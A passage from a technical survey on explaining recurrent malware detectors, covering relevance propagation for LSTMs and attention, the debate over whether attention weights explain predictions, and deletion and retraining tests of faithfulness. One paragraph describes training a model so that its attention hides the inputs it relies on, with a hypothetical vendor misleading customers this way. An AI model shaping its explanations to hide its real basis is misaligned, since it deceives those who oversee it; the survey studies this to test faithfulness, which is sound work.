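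Newer recurrent networks may need a different rule. Mamba, which also carries a state along a sequence, multiplies its output by a gate that can exceed 1. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found that sharing the score equally between the two factors in this multiplication worked better than treating one as constant. They still treated the numbers that control the state update as constants, much as the LSTM rule treats gates.

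### Adding an attention layer

An attention layer averages the hidden states, $h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, so relevance enters the recurrent network at every position instead of only the last. Each term is again a product, here of an attention weight and a hidden state.

The simplest option is to treat the attention weights as constants, as *XAI for Transformers* (2022) does for transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models. All the relevance then goes to the hidden states, as the LSTM rule gives all of it to the signal. A position gets a large share if its weight is large and its hidden state matters to the final layer. But this method ignores a hidden state's influence on the attention weights.

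Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give it that credit by splitting each product equally between weight and hidden state. For entry $k$ of the hidden state, and leaving out the stabiliser,

$$R(h_{t,k}) = \frac{\alpha_t h_{t,k}}{2\,h_{\alpha,k}}\,R(h_{\alpha,k}), \qquad R(\alpha_t) = \sum_k \frac{\alpha_t h_{t,k}}{2\,h_{\alpha,k}}\,R(h_{\alpha,k}).$$

The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax to the raw scores $e_t$:

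$$R(e_t) = e_t\Bigl(R(\alpha_t) - \alpha_t \sum_j R(\alpha_j)\Bigr).$$

From there the relevance passes through $q$, $\tanh$ and $W_a$ to the hidden states by the rules for linear layers and activation functions. The softmax does not conserve relevance among its inputs. It returns equal weights even if every raw score is zero, and Achtibat and colleagues treat this default output as a kind of bias that absorbs a share of the relevance.

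That share can be large. For example, two positions with raw scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If their hidden states are the single numbers 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted average is 0.639. This example assumes that the average's relevance is also 0.639.

| | First position | Second position | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights held constant | 0.585 | 0.054 | 0 |
| AttnLRP, through the hidden state | 0.292 | 0.027 | 0 |
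| AttnLRP, through the raw score | 0.059 | 0 | 0.260 |

AttnLRP therefore passes on 59% of the relevance in this example. Adding 1 to both raw scores would leave the weights and the output unchanged but would change the relevances of the raw scores to 0.118 and −0.059.

You et al. proved a similar dependence for products. If a network computes $2 \times 3 \times 4$ by multiplying 2 and 3 first, equal sharing gives the three factors 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the three factors get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each factor 24 in both cases.

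Neither option did better in every comparison on transformers. Achtibat et al. removed words in order of relevance from film reviews that the language model LLaMa 2-7b had classified. AttnLRP scored 2.50 on their measure of faithfulness, and constant weights scored 1.72. You et al. measured how well relevances correlated with leave-one-out results on another language model, BERT. On single sentences from reviews, the correlation was 0.52 with constant weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On full-length reviews, it was about the same for both. Arras, Puri et al. tested whether the methods picked out the subject of a verb. They found that AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama 3 and constant weights did better on GPT-2, but they could not explain the difference.

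These models stack many attention layers, whereas a trace classifier usually has one on top of an LSTM or GRU. An analyst could compute both versions and be wary of any call whose rank differs between them.

Researchers still use AttnLRP's rules, for example in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026). *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier methods ignore positional encoding, the extra input that gives a transformer the order of the words. An LSTM or GRU gets the order from reading the calls in sequence, so this objection matters only if the detector adds a positional encoding.

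### What the method requires

LRP needs the network's weights and its activations for the trace. A company explaining its own detector has both, but a customer who receives only scores from a remote service must use a method such as LIME or KernelSHAP. Warnecke and colleagues observe that stand-alone security systems often compute predictions and explanations in the same place, so access is seldom an obstacle. LRP explains a trace of any length with one forward and one backward pass. It uses no random sampling, so repeating the calculation gives the same result.

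The main practical difficulty is implementation. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) write in *Always Keep Your Promises* that existing software needs new rules or modified models whenever an architecture introduces a new kind of component. The software published with AttnLRP, for instance, supports certain transformers but no LSTM or GRU. Standard LSTM functions often return only the hidden states and the last memory cell, so the analyst may have to recompute every gate.

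Arras, Puri and colleagues describe a shortcut for transformers that also suits recurrent networks. The programmer marks certain values as constants, which changes the gradient but not the output. Multiplying this gradient by the input gives the relevance. In an LSTM, the constants would be the gates and the ratio $\tanh(u)/u$ for each activation. Without these changes, the full contribution of every product is assigned to both of its factors and can be counted twice.

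Lee and Millan Arias propose a more general solution, with rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, instead of for whole components. Their software covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 different architectures. A multiplication does not show which factor is the gate, so a general rule needs further instructions to give all the relevance to the signal. Their example rule for addition splits relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the cell with contributions of 0.45 and −0.40 and a relevance of 0.10, it would return 0.053 and 0.047, where the epsilon rule returns 0.90 and −0.80. An analyst using that rule for addition would not see that the new content had lowered the cell's value.

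Checking that the attributions add up to the score catches many programming errors. For an LSTM or GRU, the sum should be exact if every bias and the stabiliser are set to zero and any attention weights are held constant. This check cannot show whether the relevance went to the right calls, because all four gate rules in the table conserve relevance.

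## Attention weights and whether they count as explanations

Unlike the other three methods, attention needs no extra computation, because the network produces the weights every time it classifies a trace. A display can shade each call by its weight. In 2019 researchers began to test whether the most heavily weighted inputs are the ones a network relied on. The tests described here all used text or images, but many used an architecture common in trace classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM with attention on top.

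### What a weight leaves out

The attention layer averages the hidden states, $h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, and the final layer turns the average into the score $s = w^{\top}h_\alpha + b$. Because the weights sum to one, the score is also an average of scores for single positions, as Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out in *Staying True to Your Word*:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = w^{\top}h_t + b.$$

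Here $s_t$ is the score the network would return if position $t$ had all the attention weight. A display of the weights does not show these scores.

Suppose a trace has three calls and $s_t$ is 2.0 at each position. Every set of weights then gives a score of 2.0. The display might shade the first call heavily, but moving all its weight to the third call would not change the score.

Now suppose the three values are 3.0, 0 and −1.0, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

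$$0.5 \times 3.0 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-1.0) = 1.3.$$

The third call counts towards "benign" despite its positive weight. The second call has a larger weight than the third but adds nothing to the score. Multiplying each weight by its $s_t$ gives 1.5, 0 and −0.2, which add up to the score and have the right signs. Researchers usually get a similar product by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. For the score $s$, this gradient is $w^{\top}h_t$, which differs from $s_t$ only by the constant $b$.

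Even the corrected numbers apply to hidden states, which contain information about other calls. Suppose an LSTM with attention reproduces the scores of the toy classifier. After the program delays and then writes to the registry, the hidden state records both events, and it still does so after `NtClose`. The network could then reach the score of 0.90 with weights of almost 0 for the delay, 0.2 for the registry write and 0.8 for `NtClose`. Deleting `NtClose` would move its weight to the registry write and leave the score at 0.90. The display would therefore highlight the only call that has no effect and leave out the delay, whose removal lowers the score by 0.60.

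Text classifiers behave in a similar way. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation marks, which made up only 11.0% of the tokens. They suggest that the hidden states summarise the whole context instead of representing single words. To measure how alike the states are, they used conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them:

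$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(h_t, \bar h).$$

A value of 1 means all the states point in the same direction. Standard LSTMs had values between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. The more alike the states are, the closer the network is to the case where every position scores 2.0. Tutek and Šnajder measured this more directly by converting each $s_t$ into a probability. In news articles that their LSTM classified correctly, a single position gave the correct class a probability of 0.887 on average. In film reviews the average was 0.625, so the weights had more influence there.

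### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: leave-one-out, and the size of the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives averages for five of their datasets, as a range where the two classes differed.

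| Dataset | Average length in words | Gradients, bidirectional LSTM | Leave-one-out, bidirectional LSTM | Gradients, no recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (business or world news) | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
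| Anemia (hospital records) | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

The rankings agree on about two pairs in three when $\tau$ is 0.37 and about five in six when it is 0.65. The network in the last column processes each word separately before the attention layer, so a position's vector contains nothing about other words. Its much better agreement suggests that the LSTM's mixing of context is the main problem, as Jain and Wallace suspected. The hospital records are closest in length to API-call traces, and agreement was no worse on them than on short texts.

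One criticism of $\tau$ is that most words in a long text hardly matter, so any ranking orders them almost arbitrarily, which lowers the correlation. Jain and Wallace replied that this noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet on all but one dataset that correlation was much higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out. Mohankumar and colleagues instead used the Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the few largest values. For a standard LSTM, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80 on IMDb and 0.65 on Diabetes, but only 0.43 on Amazon reviews. So on some datasets, attention may pick out roughly the right few words and still rank the rest poorly.

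In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disputed most of Jain and Wallace's conclusions but found the correlation results convincing. Those results compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out, and neither is a perfect standard. For example, leave-one-out overlooks interchangeable calls, so an attention layer that rightly gave them high weights would agree with it less.

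### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace also argued that if very different attention weights would have produced the same output, the actual weights cannot explain it. They tested this in two ways, leaving the hidden states unchanged in both.

The first test shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and measured the median change in the output. Many outputs barely changed, even in texts where one word had a large weight. In one negative film review, attention highlighted the word "waste", but shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The clearest exception was the positive class of the Diabetes data, perhaps because a few words in a record are enough to indicate the diagnosis.

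In the second test they searched for "adversarial" attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was".

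Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that such a search is almost bound to succeed. In the worked example with a score of 1.3, weights of 0.433, 0.567 and 0 give the same score, with most of the weight on a call that adds nothing. The 1,000 weights for a trace of 1,000 calls need only sum to one and produce the right score, so many sets of weights can qualify. The search also bypasses the part of the network that computes the weights and treats each text separately, so no trained network has to produce the adversarial weights. They also objected that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention provides one explanation of an output, and the existence of another doesn't make it false.

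These objections are strong against the adversarial search but weaker against shuffling. If almost any arrangement of the weights gives the same output, the network is close to the case in which every position scores 2.0, and ranking positions by weight has no meaning for that text.

The effect of changing attention weights on a classifier's performance depends on the dataset and the network. When Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights of trained LSTMs, F1 fell by 3.9 points on AG News, 13.4 on IMDb and 22.4 on Anemia. On Diabetes, every change to the weights reduced F1 to zero. Adding LSTM layers reduced the loss on IMDb to 3.8 points with two layers and 1.4 with three. Tutek and Šnajder call the results for deeper networks preliminary, but these give anyone who displays attention from a detector with stacked LSTMs a reason to repeat the measurement.

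### Whether the attention layer is needed

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether attention improves classification. They compared a bidirectional LSTM with learned attention weights to the same model trained with every attention weight fixed at $1/T$. Fixing the weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped the two news datasets from their later experiments because a network that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything.

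However, a network trained without learned attention weights may learn another way to do the task, so the comparison does not show how much an existing network depends on its attention. On 20 Newsgroups, a task that hardly needs attention, Tutek and Šnajder's LSTM still lost 9.8 points of F1 when they replaced its learned attention weights with uniform ones after training.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights were much the same on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, but varied widely for negative Diabetes records. The large differences that Jain and Wallace's search found for those records are therefore less impressive than they look.

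The most original check in "Attention is not not Explanation", the guided network, tests whether attention weights are useful to a different model. This simple network processes each word separately, then averages the results with fixed weights supplied from outside. If the LSTM's attention weights mark informative words, they should improve this network too.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
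|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

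The LSTM's attention weights helped the simple network on every dataset, and they helped more than the weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary.

This result is weaker evidence that the attention weights are faithful to the LSTM. The weights come from a network that has already processed the whole text, so they can encode its prediction. For example, an LSTM might put most of its attention on `NtClose` in malicious traces and on `NtOpenFile` in benign ones. The guided network could then classify traces well based on which call had the most weight, even if neither call had affected the LSTM's decision.

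### Networks trained to attend elsewhere

The last row of the table comes from an experiment that avoids the faults of the adversarial search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second LSTM to match the outputs of the first while attending to different words. For each text, its training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

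where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original network. With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is simply the difference between the two predicted probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the adversary's weights are from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts.

On IMDb, one adversary had an F1 of 0.906 with weights that differed from the original ones by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405, and another had an F1 of 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615. On Diabetes, F1 fell more as the divergence grew, from 0.775 at 0.409 to 0.690 at 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easily the weights can change, but that on some tasks an LSTM can produce the same predictions with very different weights.

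Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment and doubted that much can be concluded from it. The adversary learns to copy the original network's outputs, including its mistakes, so it may learn to rely on the same patterns in the data. Without knowing which words matter, nobody can tell whether attention weights far from the original's are wrong or a second good explanation.

The adversary's weights mostly did badly as guides for the simple network. On IMDb they gave an F1 of 0.700, compared with 0.863 for uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter read this as a point in favour of ordinary attention, which had learned something about the data that the adversary's weights lacked. But the result is worrying for someone who has to trust a display of attention weights, because they can't tell from the weights alone whether the original network or the adversary produced them. The adversary classified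 reviews as accurately as the original while attending to words that were little use by themselves. It could do so because the hidden states at those positions held information from the rest of the review.

A developer could deliberately train a classifier so that its attention weights don't show which inputs it relies on. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for attention on a chosen set of task-relevant words. The networks learned to keep their attention off these words with little loss of accuracy. A company whose detector relied on recognising a sandbox's start-up routine could likewise train the attention away from the start-up calls, and its customers would see registry writes highlighted instead.

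### Removing the positions with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test, which checks only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, whatever those states contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran only the final layer. In the worked example with a score of 1.3, removing the second position changes the other weights to 0.714 and 0.286 and raises the score to 1.86. Removing the third position instead gives almost the same score, 1.88, although the two positions had different weights and only one had a negative $s_t$.

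Their classifiers sorted texts into five or ten classes, and the recurrent ones used bidirectional GRUs. The final attention layer averaged sentences in one design and words in the other. Removing the position with the most attention nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, which is the best result for attention in their work. But in the sentence-based networks, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of the texts, so the top position was rarely decisive.

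They then removed positions in ranked order until the prediction changed, so a good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient with respect to the weights alone did better. For every model with a recurrent or convolutional layer, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. The equation for $s_t$ makes this easy to understand, because the gradient, unlike the weight, reflects what a hidden state contributes.

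In recurrent networks that averaged words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of several hundred words before the prediction changed. When they replaced the recurrent layer, a GRU, with convolutions that combine only neighbouring words, they had to remove far fewer. With neither layer, they had to remove fewer still, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did. The GRU had evidently spread the evidence from a few words over many positions.

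Leaving out the GRU lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points. If the order of calls adds as little as Merilehto's results suggest, attention over plain call embeddings could be nearly as accurate on traces and much easier to interpret.

### The missing sign

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often a highlighted input had actually lowered the model's confidence in its prediction. Their test removes the input with the largest absolute attribution. If the attribution is positive, confidence should fall, and if it is negative, confidence should rise. Any other result is a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing the input: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token.

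Their simpler models put attention on top of an LSTM, a convolutional network or image features. In these models, raw attention failed the test in 31% of cases, compared with 43% for random attributions, 10% for integrated gradients and 7% for attention multiplied by its gradient. An analyst who looked at the input with the most raw attention would therefore have been misled about the direction of its effect nearly one time in three.

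The gradient helps partly by supplying the sign and partly by identifying a better input. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%. Multiplying it by only the sign of the gradient reduced the rate to 16%, by only the gradient's size to 15%, and by the full gradient to 2%.

Other tests can easily miss the problem. Liu and colleagues found that, on established tests that remove many inputs at once, raw attention sometimes scored as well as attention multiplied by its gradient, even where raw attention's violation rate was about 40%. The violation test is also limited, since it checks a single input and depends on how the model responds to altered data.

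### Which sense of "explanation"

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers count any plausible account of a decision as an explanation, whether or not it is faithful. By that definition, the existence of other possible attention weights doesn't count against attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace, however, wanted to know which inputs were responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that for this purpose it matters whether a network could have made the same prediction with very different attention weights.

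Attention weights are indisputably accurate in a third, limited sense, because they are exactly the proportions in which the layer mixed the hidden states. Treating a weight as the importance of a hidden state is doubtful, and treating it as the importance of the call at that position requires a further assumption. Serrano and Smith tested the first interpretation, Jain and Wallace tested the second, and raw attention on recurrent networks did poorly in both cases.

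An analyst investigating an alarm needs the larger claim to be true, because they will look up calls, not hidden states. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), by Bastings and Filippova, argues that people who display attention weights usually want to know which inputs mattered most, and that input attribution methods such as gradients, LRP and removal suit that purpose better. These methods also have faults, but they account for the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes a single step. The argument is hard to refute for a trained recurrent detector, but it is weaker if the developers can still change the network.

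### Changing the network so that the weights mean more

Mohankumar and colleagues tried to make the hidden states less alike. Their Orthogonal LSTM computes a hidden state $\hat h_t$ as usual and then subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the sum $\bar h_t$ of all earlier states:

$$h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t^{\top}\bar h_t}{\bar h_t^{\top}\bar h_t}\,\bar h_t .$$

The Diversity LSTM keeps the standard LSTM equations and adds conicity, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. On IMDb, this reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. The Orthogonal LSTM risked a larger drop in accuracy, losing about five percentage points on Diabetes.

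With either change, shuffling the weights changed the output much more, and removing the positions with the most attention usually changed the prediction sooner. The Diversity LSTM also cut the share of attention on punctuation in the Yelp dataset from 28.6% to 3.1%. Human judges preferred its attention maps in 62% to 99% of examples, depending on the dataset, but these preferences measure plausibility.

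Making the states different from each other does not ensure that the state at position $t$ is mainly about call $t$. Tutek and Šnajder addressed this directly. One of their methods, tying, adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state and the embedding at the same position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - x_t\rVert^2,$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method hides some of the words during training and makes the network predict each one from the hidden state at its position. On IMDb, tying increased the loss in F1 from shuffling from 13.4 to 43.3 points, while F1 with the proper weights fell only from 88.3% to 87.1%. Simply attaching the embedding to the hidden state had almost no effect there.

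A greater loss from shuffling shows that the weights matter to the output, but it doesn't prove that each weight measures what its word contributed. Tutek and Šnajder say that their methods are not foolproof. Predicting hidden calls in traces has the advantage of needing no labels.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, gave each word in the vocabulary a score that doesn't depend on context. The network multiplies this score into the attention-weighted average, so that $h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t\, u_t\, h_t$, where $u_t$ is the score of the word at position $t$. They removed words from the input and ran the whole network again. The table shows results for the simplest version of their method, averaged over five datasets.

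| Network and ranking | Predictions changed by removing the top word: before | after | Share of words removed before the prediction changed: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, raw attention | 6.2% | 4.8% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| GRU, raw attention | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| LSTM, attention × gradient | 8.3% | 12.8% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| GRU, attention × gradient | 8.3% | 14.2% | 0.43 | 0.16 |

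Raw attention became slightly worse at finding the single most important word and somewhat better at ranking the rest. The large gains were all for attention multiplied by its gradient. This is expected from the formula, since the new score $u_t$ is part of the gradient but not of the weight. Anyone who adopted the method but still displayed the raw weights would leave out the information it adds.

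Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their best ranking needed fewer removals than leave-one-out, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method in 40 of 50 comparisons. But these comparisons applied the other methods to networks without the new scores. Those methods usually needed fewer removals too when applied to networks with the scores, so part of the advantage may be that these networks' predictions are easier to change. The scores would be easy to inspect for API calls, because Cuckoo's vocabulary would need only 312.

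Attention can also be trained directly. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained an LSTM to classify how one entity in a sentence affects or regards another, and penalised differences between its attention and the words that human annotators had marked as decisive. To test faithfulness, they found the word whose masking lowered the model's confidence most and recorded where it ranked by attention weight.

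On a dataset where annotators had marked fewer than two words per sentence on average, the number of words a reader needed to check fell from 8.5 to 2.0 for correct predictions. Training on a hundred annotated examples reduced it to 2.1. On a second dataset, with longer marked passages, people also preferred the trained attention, but a reader needed to check 17 words, and the most influential word ranked lower than it would in a random order. Training a malware detector on analysts' markings could similarly direct its attention to the calls that analysts expect while its decision depends on others.

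### Checks before showing the weights

An API-trace detector may behave differently from these text classifiers, so its developers need to test it themselves. These checks are based on the experiments above, with some additions for traces.

1. Look at the weights of a few hundred traces. If they are all close to $1/T$, the attention layer may not have learned anything. Tutek and Šnajder found that scaled dot-product attention always ended up uniform with PyTorch's default starting values, until they changed them. Padding should have no weight at all.
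2. Retrain the detector with uniform weights and compare the two versions at the false-alarm rate used in practice. If they catch the same malware, the attention layer is unnecessary, and the simplest course is to remove it.
3. Shuffle the weights of the trained detector 100 times for each trace, with the hidden states fixed. This takes little time, because only the average and the final layer need recomputing. If the score hardly moves, the weights for that trace should not be displayed.
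4. Compute $s_t$ for every position and compare the ranking by $\alpha_t$ with the ranking by $\alpha_t s_t$. A highlighted call with a negative $s_t$ lowered the malware score. If the final classifier has several layers, the gradient has to take the place of $s_t$.
5. Train a guided network that processes each call separately, once with uniform weights, once with weights it learns itself and once with the detector's weights. As a control, train another network on the detector's weights alone, without the calls. If that network can also separate malware from benign programs, the weights are passing on the verdict, and a good result from the guided network means little.
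6. Delete the calls with the most attention from the trace and run the whole detector again, then do the same with an equal number of random calls. Zeroing weights in the attention layer isn't enough, because the remaining hidden states may still contain information about the deleted calls.
7. Find out whether anything reaches the final classifier without passing through the attention layer, as the last hidden state and the record of events did in Athiwaratkun and Stokes's detector. Replacing the attention average with its mean over the training data, while leaving the other inputs alone, gives a rough idea of how much of the score the weights can account for.

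## Testing faithfulness and how the methods score

The most common test of faithfulness is to delete the calls that an explanation ranks highest and run the detector again. The test works for LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and attention, but the result depends on the network and the removal rule as well as the explanation.

### Deletion curves

Suppose an explanation ranks the $T$ calls of a trace from most to least important. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for the class it predicted, and let $x_{\setminus k}$ be the trace without the $k$ highest-ranked calls. Plotting $f(x_{\setminus k})$ against $k$ gives a deletion curve. Warnecke and colleagues call each point on the curve the descriptive accuracy:

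$$DA_k = f(x_{\setminus k}).$$

With a good ranking the curve drops early, so the area under it is small. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, describe a measure that averages the falls instead:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\bigl(f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})\bigr).$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the calls with the highest attributions are removed first, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the AOPC when the calls with the lowest attributions are removed first. It should be low, because removing unimportant calls should make little difference to the classifier's output.

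In the toy classifier, *a* is the delay, *b* the registry write and *c* the irrelevant `NtClose`. Four of the six possible orders of removal give these results:

| Order of removal | Score after one, two and three removals | Mean fall |
|---|---|---|
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.767 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.733 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 0.90, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.500 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 0.90, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.467 |

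LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out all rank *b* first, *a* second and *c* last. This ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.767 and a sufficiency of 0.467, and no other ranking does better on either measure. The attention weights in the earlier example rank `NtClose` first and the delay last, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.500. The average comprehensiveness over all six orders is 0.644, so the attention ranking does worse on this measure than a random ranking would on average.

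A deletion curve tests only how a method ranks the calls by importance. LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out gave the registry write different values, but they receive the same score because they rank the calls in the same order.

Averaging over a whole trace also hides mistakes at the top of the ranking. If a single call in a trace of 1,000 accounts for a fall of 0.80, the mean fall is 0.800 when the explanation ranks that call first and 0.785 when it ranks it twentieth. An analyst who looks up only the top ten calls would miss it in the second case. For long traces, the falls after the first few removals are more informative than the average.

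### When the altered trace is unfamiliar

The main objection to deletion tests is that the score may fall because the altered trace is unlike anything in the network's training data. Suppose a version of the toy classifier returns 0.10 whenever a trace contains the token that replaces a removed call. Removing the irrelevant `NtClose` then lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.10. Every order of removal gives a mean fall of 0.80, so every ranking looks excellent.

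Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be for photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information that a network needs, but the original network could not use it.

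The same problem can affect API-call traces and the static malware features that Mohseni and colleagues studied. Some deletion tests may still be useful, because a network may handle some strange inputs well, but a fall in the score needs a point of comparison.

### Comparison with random rankings

The comparison that needs the least computation is to remove calls in random order, which takes only a few more runs of the detector. For the version of the toy classifier that fails on any removed call, a random ranking also has a mean fall of 0.80, so the score does not distinguish it from the ranking being tested.

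Hooker and colleagues added a second control, a filter that marks the edges in an image without using the network. A similar control for traces would rank calls by how rare they are in the training data. An analyst learns little about the detector from an explanation that does no better than this ranking.

Comparing a method with random rankings corrects for the average disturbance that removing calls causes, but the method may select calls whose removal disturbs the network more than average. If an explanation highlights the calls that open files, deleting them breaks many later steps in the trace, whereas random deletion mostly removes less critical calls. Part of the larger fall in the network's malware score may then come from the broken trace rather than from lost evidence of malware.

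### Removing calls and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR). Applied to traces, it has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute attributions for every trace in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked calls in each trace, say the top 10%, with a fixed token.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training traces and measure its accuracy on the altered test traces.
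4. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the results with those for random removal.

The token appears throughout the new network's training data, so it is no longer an unfamiliar input. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing calls at random, the explanation has identified calls that carry information about the class.

On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients) did no better than random removal. Only two methods clearly did better, and both combine the results from many noisy copies of an image. The experiment compared 18 rankings at five levels of removal on each collection, with five networks for each combination, for a total of 1,350 networks.

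Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the accuracy is that of new networks, which may rely on different calls than the detector being explained. Redundancy causes another problem. If a detector recognises a malware family by one of two calls that always occur together, a faithful explanation highlights only the call it uses. Once that call is removed, the new network can learn to use the other, so accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the faithful explanation no credit.

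Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR can also score attribution maps too favourably. They blurred attribution maps for images before removing pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads the largest values to neighbouring pixels improved it in 74.

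Removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out solid patches, which neighbouring pixels cannot make up for. On photographs of birds, retrained networks were 71% accurate after half of the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither choice used any knowledge of the network. Song and colleagues tested only images. In traces, a method that highlights runs of adjacent calls, as LEMNA tends to, might gain a similar advantage over one that highlights scattered calls. A fair random baseline would then have to remove runs of about the same length.

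### Recursive ROAR on LSTMs with attention

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, modified ROAR to handle redundancy. After each round, they compute new attributions from the retrained network and mask another 10% of the words, leaving the earlier ones masked. If the retrained network has started relying on a redundant word, a faithful explanation will highlight it, and the next round masks it. On artificial data with four redundant features, this recursive version matched the correct result, but the original ROAR did not.

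They summarise the outcome in one number, the relative area between curves (RACU). Let $p(r)$ be the performance after masking the share $r$ of the words that the method ranks highest, and let $b(r)$ be the performance after masking the same share at random:

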